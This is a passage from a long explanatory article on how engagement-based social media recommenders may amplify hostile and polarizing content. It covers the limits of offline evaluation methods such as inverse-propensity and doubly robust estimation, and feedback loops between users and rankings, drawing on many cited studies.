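Of the three claims, the one about attitudes has the weakest support. The feed contained far more outrage than a chronological one but barely affected how people felt. However, Brady and colleagues designed the experiment to detect effects of about 0.2 SD, so it could easily have missed a lasting effect as large as the momentary reaction in the Twitter audit. Bluesky's users also lean left, and two months is a short time to change a party loyalty. A false picture of the other side could lead to dislike later, but eight weeks of data are not enough to establish whether it does.

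### How a few active users can steer everyone's feed

Only 13.6% of participants in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic content at all, and the most active 5% accounted for 75% of that engagement. On average, members of that 5% therefore engaged with toxic posts about 57 times as often as other participants. A recommender that learns from the total number of likes and replies learns about toxic posts mainly from this small and unusual group.

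The three feeds did not significantly change how often participants engaged with toxic posts, although the analysis could not rule out small effects. A company that tested whether its new version made users behave more toxically would have found no significant effect, even though those users were seeing 13–17% more toxic content.

Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, in *Ranking for engagement* (2026), built a mathematical model of how an active minority can shape what everyone reads. Its users and news items are spread along a line, with most of them near the middle and fewer towards the left and right ends. The middle also represents the truth about some question, such as the benefits of a vaccine. Users arrive one after another, and each goes through the same steps:

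1. The user clicks on an item. Most users prefer items from their own side of the middle, and all of them are more likely to click on items near the top of the ranking.
2. After reading the item, the user may "highlight" it, which stands for a like or a share. Users only highlight items close to their own position.
3. The platform adds 1 point to the item's popularity for the click and, if the user highlighted it, a further η points.
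4. The platform ranks the items by popularity for the next user.

The crucial assumption concerns who highlights. In the simplest version of the model, the probability that a user is the highlighting type is

p = 1 − e^(−z²/2)

where z is the user's distance from the middle, in standard deviations. The probability is 12% for someone half an SD from the middle, 39% at one SD and 86% at two. Extreme users are rare in the model, but they highlight much more.

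In the long run, the clicks an item attracts are roughly proportional to 1 + ημ, multiplied by how common items of its kind are, where η sets how much highlights count and μ is the number of highlights the item can expect per click. Suppose that moderate items earn 5 highlights per 100 clicks and fairly extreme ones earn 20. If η is 0, neither kind has an advantage. At η = 10 the factors are 1.5 and 3, so an extreme item gets twice the boost of a moderate one. At η = 100 they are 6 and 21, and the extreme item gets 3.5 times the boost. Moderate users then click on extreme items more often, even though their tastes haven't changed, because other people's highlights have put those items at the top.

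In simulations by Germano and colleagues, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the distance between what left-leaning and right-leaning users clicked on from 1.8 to 2.8. The average distance between the items people read and the truth grew from 2.4 to 3.6. Engagement also rose, so a platform that judged the change by engagement would keep it. The model measures polarization in what people read and does not track their opinions, so it can explain amplification but cannot establish that attitudes change.

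The result also reverses if everyone is equally likely to highlight. Most highlights then come from the middle, where most users are, and a higher η pushes moderate items up the ranking. The two sides read items that are more similar and closer to the truth, and engagement still rises. A team that sees engagement rise therefore cannot tell which of the two cases it is in without checking which users are engaging.

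The assumption that extreme users highlight more has some support for political news. Germano and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Bakshy, Messing and Adamic of more than 10 million American Facebook users, which found that shares of political and other serious news were concentrated at the two ideological extremes, while shares of sport, entertainment and travel stories were not. Giving more weight to shares could therefore be divisive for election news but harmless for recipes on the same platform. Germano and colleagues also find survey evidence consistent with their model in the period after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018.

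In the model, users highlight what they agree with, and committed partisans promote posts for their own side. Epstein and colleagues instead suspect that the trouble on X comes from people replying to what they reject. Giving replies less weight would weaken the second effect but might leave the first unchanged, or even strengthen it if shares then counted for relatively more.

Personalization does not solve the problem in Germano and colleagues' model. When the platform gave each side its own ranking and gave less weight to the other side's clicks and highlights, engagement rose again and the two sides' reading moved further apart. This happened whether or not extreme users highlighted more than moderate ones.

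### The case for engagement, and the trouble with asking

Defenders of engagement metrics can accept much of this and still prefer them, because every user produces the data on every visit at almost no cost, and people do tend to engage with things they value. The studies above partly support that second reason. X users liked and reposted what matched their values, and Twitter users slightly preferred the recommended tweets overall. Those tweets made readers happier by 0.12 standard deviations, but also angrier by 0.27.

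A company also wants its users to come back next year. If hostile posts eventually drive people away, a measure of long-term retention should penalize those posts even if a count of this week's replies does not. Milli and colleagues predicted that recommended tweets would leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because platforms test their recommenders for retention. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. If Twitter's retention tests filtered out upsetting posts, they did not do so thoroughly.

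Experiments that reduce hostile content give mixed evidence about its value to a platform. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025) describes one by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, who recruited 742 users of Facebook, X and YouTube in the summer of 2022. For six weeks, a browser extension hid toxic posts and comments from a random subset of them. Germano and colleagues report that engagement fell. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes the experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which produced no statistically significant change in the usual engagement metrics. Hiding posts leaves users with less to read than reordering them does, which may account for some of the difference. Neither result shows what happens to retention over a year or more, so the defence remains plausible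 but unproven.

An alternative is to rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues tried this with the roughly twenty tweets each participant had judged. They scored a tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. The resulting feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

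It achieved this almost entirely by removing tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about the two groups afterwards did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's. People had asked for a more agreeable feed and got a more one-sided one. Epstein has a similar worry about a browser extension his team built to rank X posts by users' stated values. He told Stanford University that it could end up doing little more than echoing personal tastes.

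This may be specific to politics. Agan and colleagues (2023), discussed by Milli and colleagues, found the opposite on Facebook when they defined groups by race or religion. Ranking by engagement increased exposure to people's own group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. People may favour their own race or religion by reflex but their own party on purpose. If so, asking users to reflect would weaken their bias towards their own race or religion and strengthen their bias towards their own party.

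The Twitter result also comes from a very small pool. Twitter's recommender had chosen about half of the twenty tweets, and civil tweets from the other side may have been scarce. A platform could search millions of posts for ones that users would welcome from their opponents. But few users answer surveys, so the platform would usually have to predict their answers, much as it now predicts their clicks.

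Milli and colleagues did find a variant that avoided the one-sidedness. When a participant gave several tweets the same score, the researchers ranked those without hostility to an out-group higher. This greatly reduced hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. The improvement came from the researchers' decision to treat hostility as a harm, a judgment that was not in the participants' clicks or stated preferences. Under both of those measures, showing attacks on the other party to a user who wants to read them counts as a success.

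## Offline evaluation and the gap between logged and live behaviour

A company that counts hostility as a harm still has to estimate how much of it a new version of its recommendation algorithm would cause. The first estimate usually comes from a log of how users responded to posts the old version chose. The new version would choose different posts, and people might also respond differently once everyone had it.

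### Scoring a recommender on hidden records

In the standard method, engineers hide part of the log and check how well the new version recovers it. Suppose a user liked ten posts. The engineers train the new version on the first eight likes and hide the last two. The new version then ranks 1,000 candidate posts, and its top twenty include one of the hidden two, so its recall, the share of hidden items it recovers, is 50%. If the old version's top twenty include neither, the new version does better for this user. The engineers average these scores over many users. Another common measure, nDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit the closer a hidden item is to the top of the list.

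The score depends on which records the engineers hide. If they pick likes at random instead of taking the latest ones, the model trains partly on behaviour that came after the likes it has to predict. A model that has learned from the week after an election will look unusually good at predicting the week before. Mancino and colleagues list this leakage among the known weaknesses of offline evaluation.

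### Posts that users never saw

Users can only like posts they see, so the hidden likes all come from what the old version showed. Most possible responses are missing. For example, MovieLens 32M, a public collection of film ratings often used for offline evaluation, contains ratings for 0.18% of possible user-film pairs. Otero and Parapar (2026) explain in *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* that standard scoring counts the rest as films the user doesn't want, although the user may never have come across them. This tends to favour recommenders that concentrate on popular items, because those items have the most recorded ratings to recover. *Dear Algo* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026), which describes a tool for steering feeds on Meta's Threads, also rejects treating unshown items as evidence of dislike.

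Suppose the old version showed a conservative user 200 of the 10,000 posts available last month, none of them from a left-leaning local paper. If the user would have liked 5% of the other 9,800, the log is missing 490 likes. A new version that recommends ten of those 490 posts, some from the local paper, gets no credit for them. A version that recommends the same commentators as before probably recovers some of the logged likes that were withheld for testing. This scoring favours versions that resemble the old one, which are not always more divisive. If the old version showed few hostile posts, a new version that promotes them will also recover few of the withheld likes and may fail offline evaluation for that reason.

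Exposure bias distorts logged data because the old recommender decided what each user could respond to. Researchers can measure it with KuaiRand, a public log from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which sometimes replaced a recommended video with one drawn at random from a fixed pool. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared viewing of recommended and randomly inserted videos, using the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos. On average, people watched 34% of a video the recommender had chosen and 13% of one inserted at random. Differences in how much of the same videos people watched accounted for about 73% of the average gap across content categories, and differences in the mix of videos accounted for the rest. The recommender presumably sent each video to people likely to watch it, but a video's position in the list may also have mattered, and the data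 omit it.

The order of the categories was more stable. Seven of the ten most-watched categories were the same in both kinds of record, and the rank correlation across all 38 was 0.78. A log can therefore be fairly reliable for predicting which of two things people prefer but unreliable for predicting how much they would like either, which matters for divisive content. If the old version showed angry posts mainly to people who enjoy them, the log contains little evidence of how everyone else would react.

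### Three kinds of distribution shift

A log reflects which users and posts were on the platform, which posts the old version chose, and how people responded. Engineers deliberately change which posts are chosen, and they can calculate the size of that change. Distribution shift, a difference between test data and the data a system receives in use, can also arise from changes in the users and posts on the platform or in how people respond.

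In covariate shift, the mix of users or posts changes while everyone responds as before. Suppose engineers evaluate a new version of the algorithm in March, when 2% of available posts attack a political party, and find that these posts fill 3% of the feed, 1.5 times their share of available posts. By October, campaigns have raised the share of attack posts to 10%, and the same version fills 15% of the feed with them. The mix of users matters too. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking (2026)* reports that a new ranking model raised time spent by 2.38% among daily users and 0.82% among monthly users, with no detectable gain among new members. An influx of occasional users would change the average effect even if each group behaved as before.

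In concept shift, the same people respond differently to the same posts. A post questioning a county's vote count might draw angry replies from 1% of viewers in June and 10% in the week after a disputed election. An estimate based on June's log would then be too low by a factor of ten. The Bluesky experiment may be a real example, since its engagement-based feed amplified political content and moral outrage more after the 2024 election than before it. However, users may have written different posts after the election rather than responded differently to the same ones.

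The new version can also change how people behave. If it gives replies more weight, politicians may notice that insults now reach more people and write more of them, and readers who see more insults may start to reply in kind. Engineers can partly correct for changes the new version didn't cause by using a recent log, or by giving more weight to groups that have grown. But until the launch, every log comes from a platform where politicians had no such incentive. The change in behaviour can then grow as engineers retrain their models on it.

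### Reweighting the log

Held-out scoring measures how well a recommender matches past behaviour. A more ambitious method estimates what average response the new version would have received. Let s be a situation (a user at a given moment), k a post, and m(k,s) the average response to that post in that situation. If p(s) is how often each situation occurs and new(k|s) is the probability that the new version shows post k, the average response under the new version is

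V = Σₛ p(s) Σₖ new(k|s) × m(k,s)

The log contains responses to posts that appeared with the old version's probabilities, old(k|s). Multiplying and dividing by those probabilities leaves V unchanged:

V = Σₛ p(s) Σₖ old(k|s) × [new(k|s) / old(k|s)] × m(k,s)

This is now an average over the old version's impressions, which are what the log samples. Engineers can therefore estimate V with a simple mean over N logged impressions, where rᵢ is the recorded response:

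estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ × new(kᵢ|sᵢ) / old(kᵢ|sᵢ)

The inverse-propensity estimate weights each logged response by the inverse of the post's propensity, which is the probability that the old version would show it. Pollsters do something similar when they reach half as many young people as they should and count each one twice.

Suppose the old version shows hostile posts in 1 of every 1,000 impressions and the new one would show them in 1 of every 10. The engineers have 10,000 records and want to know how often users would reply.

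| | Share under old version | Share under new version | Records | Weight of each record | Replies in log | Contribution to estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 0.1% | 10% | 10 | 100 | 3 | 3.0 points |
| Other posts | 99.9% | 90% | 9,990 | 0.90 | 200 | 1.8 points |

The estimated reply rate is 4.8%, plus or minus about 3.4 points, compared with 2.0% under the old version. Ten records carry a tenth of the total weight, and the three replies among them account for well over half of the estimate. If one more of those ten people had replied, the estimate would be 5.8%. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is a record's weight, gives about 925, so the reweighted log is about as informative as 925 equally weighted records.

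*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (Li, 2026) found that this loss of information depends mainly on how much the old and new versions' choices differ. A change that greatly alters how much hostile content people see is therefore harder to evaluate from a log than one that barely alters the feed.

Engineers often reduce the noise by limiting the weights, which can hide the effect they are looking for. If they raised every probability below 0.01 under the old version to 0.01, each hostile post in the example would have a weight of 10 instead of 100. The estimate would fall from 4.8% to 2.1%, almost the same as under the old version.

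A large platform with billions of records can make precise estimates when its engineers sort posts into two broad kinds. With a billion impressions, the example would include a million hostile posts, and the margin of error would be negligible even without a limit on the weights. Billions of records may still be too few to evaluate whole feeds, because ten posts can appear in more than 3.6 million orders, and the log may contain few examples of any one order.

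More data doesn't help if the old version never showed hostile posts. The weight for those posts would be 0.1 divided by zero, and there would be no records to apply it to. The sum would cover only the other posts and come to 1.8%, as if nobody would reply to a hostile post. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) prove that the formula underestimates in such cases. Underestimating a benefit makes engineers cautious, but underestimating a harm, such as angry replies or reports, makes the new version look safer than it is. A common variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N would give 2.0% here, as if people replied to hostile posts as often as to others.

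A recommender that sorts posts by score always shows each user one particular order, so its log has no data on how that user would respond to any other. Tanaka and colleagues say that large industrial systems often work this way. In their small example, three items can appear in six orders. The old system always uses one order and the new system uses that one only 10% of the time, so the log covers a tenth of what the new system would do. They propose using the randomness in users' clicks instead, since people sometimes click on items low in the list. This helps to estimate what happens after a click, such as a purchase, but it leaves out any effect on people who read a hostile post without clicking on it.

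The more general remedy is to make some of the old version's choices random and record the probabilities. Random choices expose users to posts they may not want, so companies try to use few of them. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, simulated a service with 10,000 items and a new version that would recommend only the ten best. A thousand records from a log that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from purely random recommendations. But engineers can only concentrate the log this way if they have some idea of what the new version will choose. If they have no idea, purely random recommendations protect them best against the worst case.

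### What doubly robust estimates repair

A doubly robust estimate combines reweighting with a model that predicts users' responses. Engineers use the model to predict the response to everything the new version would show, then correct it with the log:

estimate = (1/N) Σᵢ [ g(new,sᵢ) + wᵢ × (rᵢ − g(kᵢ,sᵢ)) ]

Here g(kᵢ,sᵢ) is the model's prediction for the post in the log, g(new,sᵢ) is its average prediction for the posts the new version would show in the same situation, and wᵢ is the weight from the inverse-propensity formula. Where the model's predictions are too high, the recorded responses lower the estimate.

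The main advantage of the doubly robust estimate is that it protects against mistakes in either the model or the weights. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, showed that its average error is the product of the model's error and the proportional error in the weights. Suppose 30% of people would reply to a hostile post but the model predicts 35%, and the engineers have also overstated the old probabilities, so that every weight is a fifth too small. The model alone gives 35%, and reweighting alone gives 24%. The doubly robust estimate is 35 − 0.8 × 5 = 31%, off by a fifth of the model's error. If either the model or the weights were exactly right, the average error would be zero. In Li's benchmark, estimating the old probabilities instead of knowing them damaged the inverse-propensity estimate more than anything else Li tried, but barely affected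 the doubly robust one.

The method is less effective at reducing noise. In the example with ten hostile posts, even a perfect model would narrow the margin of error only from 3.4 to about 2.9 points, because chance still plays a large part in whether each of ten people replies. If the old version showed no hostile posts, the estimate for them is just the model's prediction based on other posts, with no records to correct it. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) describes three ways to handle such gaps: forbid the choices that the log doesn't cover, extrapolate from the ones it does, or limit which new versions engineers may consider. Forbidding choices or limiting the candidates makes the estimate more reliable, but the company may then learn nothing about the version it wanted to launch.

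Neither method can estimate an outcome that nobody logged. Both formulas average r, so if r records whether someone replied, the result is a reply rate. Most logs contain no survey answers, and reweighting replies cannot measure how warmly people feel towards the other party.

Reweighting also can't recover how people would respond to a feed that nobody had. The ten hostile posts in the example went to users who saw about one such post in every thousand, but the new version would show them one in every ten. Someone might argue with a single insult but ignore the fiftieth, or become angrier each time. Douglas and colleagues assume that a response depends only on what the system shows that user at that moment. They consider this reasonable for a streaming service with a single recommendation slot and no interaction between users, but say it may fail for feeds with many slots and for social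 platforms. This limitation is more serious than noise for judging polarization, because a larger log of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

### How offline scores compare with better evidence

Offline estimates can be accurate when their assumptions roughly hold. In an early example, *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) evaluated recommendations for the news on Yahoo's front page. They used only the logged visits in which the old system had happened to show the article that the new one would have chosen, and the results agreed well with live tests. At Netflix, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, used reweighted logs to estimate how much engagement the company would lose by removing particular rows of titles from its home page. Across 11 A/B tests, the estimates accounted for 82%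 of the variation in the measured effects. Such estimates are harder to make for social platforms. Many don't record the probability of each choice their system makes, as Netflix does, and on all of them users write the posts and argue beneath them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their observational study of the Threads tool did not meet the requirements for this kind of estimate.

Simulations let researchers separate the effect of a biased log from the effect of changing users. Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments. They trained each recommender on a set of initial ratings, scored it offline, and then let it recommend items to artificial users while it kept retraining on the results. Recommenders with better offline scores tended to receive higher user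 ratings in all six environments, although beyond a certain point further offline gains brought little improvement. The initial ratings came from randomly chosen pairs of users and items, so they had no exposure bias. The study therefore tested offline evaluation on better data than most platforms have.

It also produced a clear case of a recommender changing users' tastes. In one environment, each recommendation increased the user's liking for that topic and reduced their liking for the others. A simple recommender called TopPop, which offers everyone the items with the highest average ratings, had nearly the same offline nDCG as one that made random predictions, but it earned much higher ratings once running. Users started with an average preference of about 3 for each topic on a five-point scale, and by the end two topics had averages above 4.5. TopPop's advantage came from this change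 in tastes, since it did no better than the random recommender when tastes were held fixed.

This shows that two recommenders can have almost identical offline scores and very different effects on users. The live measure would not have revealed a problem either, because it counted the change in tastes as better performance. But the programmers wrote the rule by which tastes changed, so the result isn't evidence that real tastes change in the same way or as much. Users also moved towards the same topics, which isn't polarization.

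*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) studied the problem that Krauth and colleagues had removed. It ranked 45 recommendation models, many with several settings, by ordinary held-out scoring on sparse data, then ranked them again using much fuller records of what users liked. The film records came from 51 MovieLens users who had judged a large pool of recommendations. The short-video records came from KuaiRec, another Kuaishou dataset, in which 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 videos.

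They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical).

| | Agreement between sparse and fuller rankings (τ) | Share of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, best result for top-10 lists of very interesting films | 0.29 | about 65% |
| MovieLens, best result overall | 0.43 | about 72% |
| KuaiRec, best result | −0.17 | about 42% |
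| KuaiRec, worst result | −0.59 | about 21% |

On KuaiRec, choosing between two models by tossing a coin would have worked better than trusting the sparse scores. None of the designs that Parajuli and colleagues tried, such as ranking fewer candidates or requiring more viewing before a video counted as a success, made the agreement positive. Even on MovieLens, the model that was best at producing short lists of films that users found very interesting ranked no higher than 23rd under any sparse design.

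These results don't show that offline evaluation usually picks the wrong model. The KuaiRec data had lost their time order, so the researchers could not train on earlier behaviour and test on later behaviour. They also treated viewing time as a rating, which may have put some models at a disadvantage. The MovieLens results may be too favourable because the fuller judgments came from a source whose collection method gave extra weight to popular films. Neither dataset is about politics. The study does show that a good held-out score needs some check against fuller data before it can be taken as evidence of what users prefer, and preference is a much simpler outcome than polarization.

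One proposed solution is to fill in the missing judgments with a language model. Otero and Parapar used one to write a profile of each user's tastes and then judge films the user had not rated. With the best prompts, this weakened the link between a recommender's score and its preference for popular films. On a collection of 10,000 already popular books, the same method mostly strengthened that link. The method can reduce the penalty for recommending something unfamiliar, but it only predicts what users would like, without observing how they would react.

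### A cheap filter for bad candidates

Defenders of offline evaluation can accept that logged and live behaviour differ, because companies use it to reject poor ideas, not to make the final decision. NetEase, a Chinese internet company, uses an automated system to propose and evaluate changes to the recommender in its gaming-community app. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) reports 1,586 completed offline evaluations over several months. The system kept 3.8% of the candidates for one feed and 5.0% for the other. Engineers then chose which packages to test live, and nine launch reviews recorded gains in live use. Testing every candidate live would have taken far longer and exposed users to many worse versions.

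*A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (Konishi, 2026) shows that offline evaluation can sometimes pick the better algorithm more often than an A/B test does. This is because an A/B test compares two separate groups of users, which differ a little by chance, whereas offline evaluation scores both versions on the same log. If that log happens to contain unusually active users, both scores rise and the comparison suffers less. Offline checks also help find bugs. LinkedIn's engineers found many by scoring the same logged sessions offline and on the live system and examining the differences.

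Errors in offline filtering can accumulate. NetEase's system accepted a change if it raised the score by enough in a single run, and the accepted version became the baseline for the next round. The threshold was probably 0.001, about as large as the ordinary spread between candidates, so a change could win by luck and become the baseline for later ones. The records don't link offline results to live ones, so it is impossible to calculate how often offline winners failed with real users.

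For polarization, the larger problem is that the filter selects for engagement. NetEase's offline score combines clicks and viewing time. A social platform using a similar score could reject a version that reduced hostile posts but also slightly reduced clicks, and engineers would never test it live. Additional limits can prevent this. NetEase's system rejects any candidate that harms certain protected metrics, however good its main score, and a social platform could protect a measure of hostile content in the same way.

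Comparing the content of the feeds that the old and new versions produce would avoid several of the difficulties above, because it needs no record of how users responded. Engineers could take last week's candidate posts, rank them with both versions and have a classifier label the top fifty in each feed. If the share labelled hostile rose from 3% to 5%, they would see the increase before any live test, even if the old version had never shown some of those posts. The result would depend on the classifier's accuracy, and it would cover only posts that people wrote while the old version was running.

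## Feedback between users and the recommender

A test that ranks last week's posts with two versions of an algorithm compares the feeds each would give users as they are now. After launch, users react to the new feed, engineers retrain the recommender on those reactions, and the retrained recommender builds the next feed. Through this loop, a small first-week difference between the versions could grow, level off or fade over the following year, and the first week's results may look the same in all three cases.

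### Predictions that change what they predict

When a recommender predicts that a user will reply to a post, it moves the post up the feed, which makes a reply more likely. Researchers call it performative prediction when a model changes the data it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) sets out a framework for such cases and analyses what happens when engineers respond in the usual way, by repeatedly retraining the model on the newest data.

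Suppose that 2% of users would reply to a certain kind of post if the model predicted no replies at all, and that each percentage point in the prediction adds half a point by raising the post's position:

reply rate = 2% + 0.5 × prediction

If the model first predicts that 10% of users will reply, 7% do. After retraining, it predicts 7%, and 5.5% reply. With repeated retraining, both numbers approach 4%, where the prediction matches the outcome. The model is then performatively stable, which means that retraining it on the data it helped produce would not change it.

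A stable model can still do harm. In the example, users reply twice as often as they would if the ranking had no influence.

Whether retraining settles depends on how strong that influence is. If each one-point increase in the predicted reply rate added 1.1 points to the actual rate, the rate would climb with every retraining until it hit some other limit. The 2023 review *Performative Prediction* describes many settings in which retraining settles, including some where several models learn at once, provided that the data respond to the model in a sufficiently regular way.

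*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) addresses the case where the model strongly influences what it predicts. It assumes that some part of what the model predicts, such as a post's intrinsic quality, doesn't depend on the model. If engineers add a suitable penalty on extreme parameter values, retraining converges on the direction of that stable part (roughly, the relative weight the model gives to different features of a post), however strong the model's influence. A strong feedback loop therefore doesn't necessarily escalate without limit. But the stable part could itself be a liking for insults, and the theorem doesn't cover how the resulting feed affects people's attitudes.

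### How a small change in taste can grow

A second invented model lets the user's taste move. A user wants 5% of the posts in their feed to be hostile. The recommender knows this taste exactly and shows 1.2 times as many hostile posts, or 6%. After each round, the user's taste moves a tenth of the way towards what the feed showed:

new taste = taste + 0.1 × (1.2 × taste − taste) = 1.02 × taste

One round raises the user's taste for hostile content from 5% to 5.1%. After 50 rounds, it reaches 5% × 1.02⁵⁰, or about 13%, and about 16% of the feed is hostile. Different rules for how the feed or the user responds would give different results.

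| Rule | Taste after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed shows 1.2 times the current taste | 5.1% | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| The same, but taste also moves a twentieth of the way back to 5% each round | 5.1% | 5.9% | 7.6% |
| Feed always shows 6% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Feed matches the current taste | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Feed shows 0.8 times the current taste | 4.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% |

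Three of the rules give the same result after one round. A one-round test could measure the 0.1-point change exactly, and the team still wouldn't know whether the taste will end near 6% or near 13%. Projecting the first change over fifty rounds gives 10%, which is wrong for all three. The outcome depends on whether the feed keeps moving ahead of the user's taste and whether anything else in the user's life pulls that taste back.

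The short test is much less misleading about exposure. Under any of those three rules, 6% of the posts in the feed are hostile on the first day, compared with 5% in a feed that matched the user's taste, and a team that counts hostile posts would see the difference immediately. If the feed matches the user's taste, a short test that finds no change is also right about the long run. The test is most misleading when a team measures attitudes or habits, finds a very small change, and assumes that it will stay small.

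All of these rates are made up. For a real platform, the team would have to estimate both the multiplier and how fast users' tastes change. The rate of change is hard to observe because the recommender has only an estimate of each user's taste.

### A changed user or a changed estimate

Suppose the user's taste for hostile posts stays at 5%, but the recommender initially estimates it at 3%. As the recommender corrects this error, it shows more hostile posts and the user clicks on more of them. In the log, the user's unchanged taste appears to have grown by two-thirds.

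If the recommender is only correcting its estimate of a user's taste for hostile posts, the estimate will stop rising once it is accurate, but it can keep rising if the taste itself is growing. Engineers can also test for a change in taste by occasionally inserting hostile posts at random. A user whose taste hasn't changed will respond to those posts at the same rate in March as in January, while a user who has come to like hostility will respond more. The distinction matters for the remedy because engineers can reset an estimate in an afternoon, but doing so won't reverse a change in the user's taste.

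Four researchers at Harvard and Facebook built both quantities into one model. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, gave each item a score s for each user and turned the score into a predicted chance of a like, σ(s), with the same function that Instagram's engineers used to turn log-odds into a probability. The user's true chance of liking the item differs from the prediction by a "drift" term:

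true chance = σ(s) + γ × a(s) × r(s), with r(s) = 2.33 × s × e^(−s²)

Here γ measures how easily the user is swayed, from 0 to 1, and a(s) is the smaller of σ(s) and 1 − σ(s), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.5 and a score of 0.5, the system predicts a 62% chance of a like, but the true chance is 79%. With a score of −0.5, it predicts 38%, but the true chance is 21%. The system learns from these errors and moves its scores further from zero. At a score of 2, the gap nearly disappears, with 88.1% predicted and 88.6% true, because the user already has a firm opinion.

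Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the vector describing a user's tastes gets longer with every round. The only equilibrium is one where the system infers no preferences, and any departure from it grows. The proof requires little beyond items that vary in every feature the system uses. Amplification follows from the drift term, which assumes that the user's true taste is always a step beyond the system's estimate, in the direction the estimate already leans. The proof does not establish how fast amplification happens, and it could be slow because the drift fades at high scores.

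The simulations suggest that deleting problematic items offers little protection. When 1% of items were problematic and the user was inclined to like them, the system showed more and more of them. Cutting their share to 0.1% did not stop this, because ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones still led the system to them.

Kalimeris and colleagues then ran a live test on Facebook's video recommender, looking at borderline nudity, which Facebook permits, rather than politics. They selected users for whom such videos had averaged more than 25% of what they were shown over a week. They multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for 37,000 of these users and left the scores unchanged for another 37,000. Over three weeks, the first group saw progressively less of this material than the second, and the first group's likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

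A feedback loop would produce a gap that widens week by week. But the widening doesn't show whether users' tastes changed or only the recommender's estimates of them, since a recommender that lowered its estimate after each week of little viewing would produce the same curve even if no one's taste changed. A test of demotion also doesn't establish that tastes grow when engineers leave the ranking alone. The test's most useful result for this subject may be the commercial finding that showing heavily exposed users less of something they kept watching did not reduce engagement, at least over three weeks.

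### Live rankings that learn from their users

In the model by Germano and colleagues, a few active users push extreme items up everyone's ranking. D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2025), including Germano, tested this model with human participants in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, using a small news site they built. Participants saw ten articles about one event, from outlets across the political spectrum, clicked on one, and then said whether they would like or share it.

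In a preliminary experiment, 432 Americans saw the articles in random order. Participants favoured articles from their own side, and the top article was about twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. After clicking, about half of the strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing participants said they would like or share the article, compared with 30–40% of other participants.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 1,534 people and updated the rankings after each visit. One algorithm counted only clicks and gave everyone the same list. The other counted a like or share as 100 extra clicks and kept separate lists for the left, the centre and the right. Each algorithm had three independent runs on each of four topics, with about 253 visits per run.

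Under the click-only algorithm, centrist articles rose to an average position of 2.4 out of 10. On the separate list for right-leaning users, they averaged 5.5, while far-right articles averaged 3.2. With separate lists, left- and right-leaning users clicked about 20% more often on the most extreme articles from their own side than they did under the click-only algorithm, mostly in place of centrist ones. The distance between what the two sides read grew for three of the topics but not for gender policy.

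Every run began with a random list, so a test that stopped after the first few visitors would have found no difference between the algorithms, however good its measurements, because the algorithms had not yet learned anything. Participants also visited each topic only once, so repeated exposure to a topic could not have changed their taste. The experiment is therefore good evidence that users' clicks change the rankings, but it provides no evidence about whether the rankings change users' tastes. D'Ignazi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured clicks and not attitudes.

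The statistical results also call for some caution because the tests treated every click as independent, although each click changed the list that the next person saw, and there were only twelve runs per algorithm. The experiment also changed personalization and the reward for likes together, so the human data can't confirm the team's simulation finding that personalization did more to separate the two sides' reading.

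In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a much larger experiment that followed real users for two months on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In a spring 2022 campaign, 28 celebrities recorded clips telling viewers to go to bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user is served in a day.

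Late-night use rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Total use stayed 0.8–1.0% higher for six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games videos in users' recommendations was also 3.9% higher in relative terms, while the share of current affairs videos was 1.3% lower.

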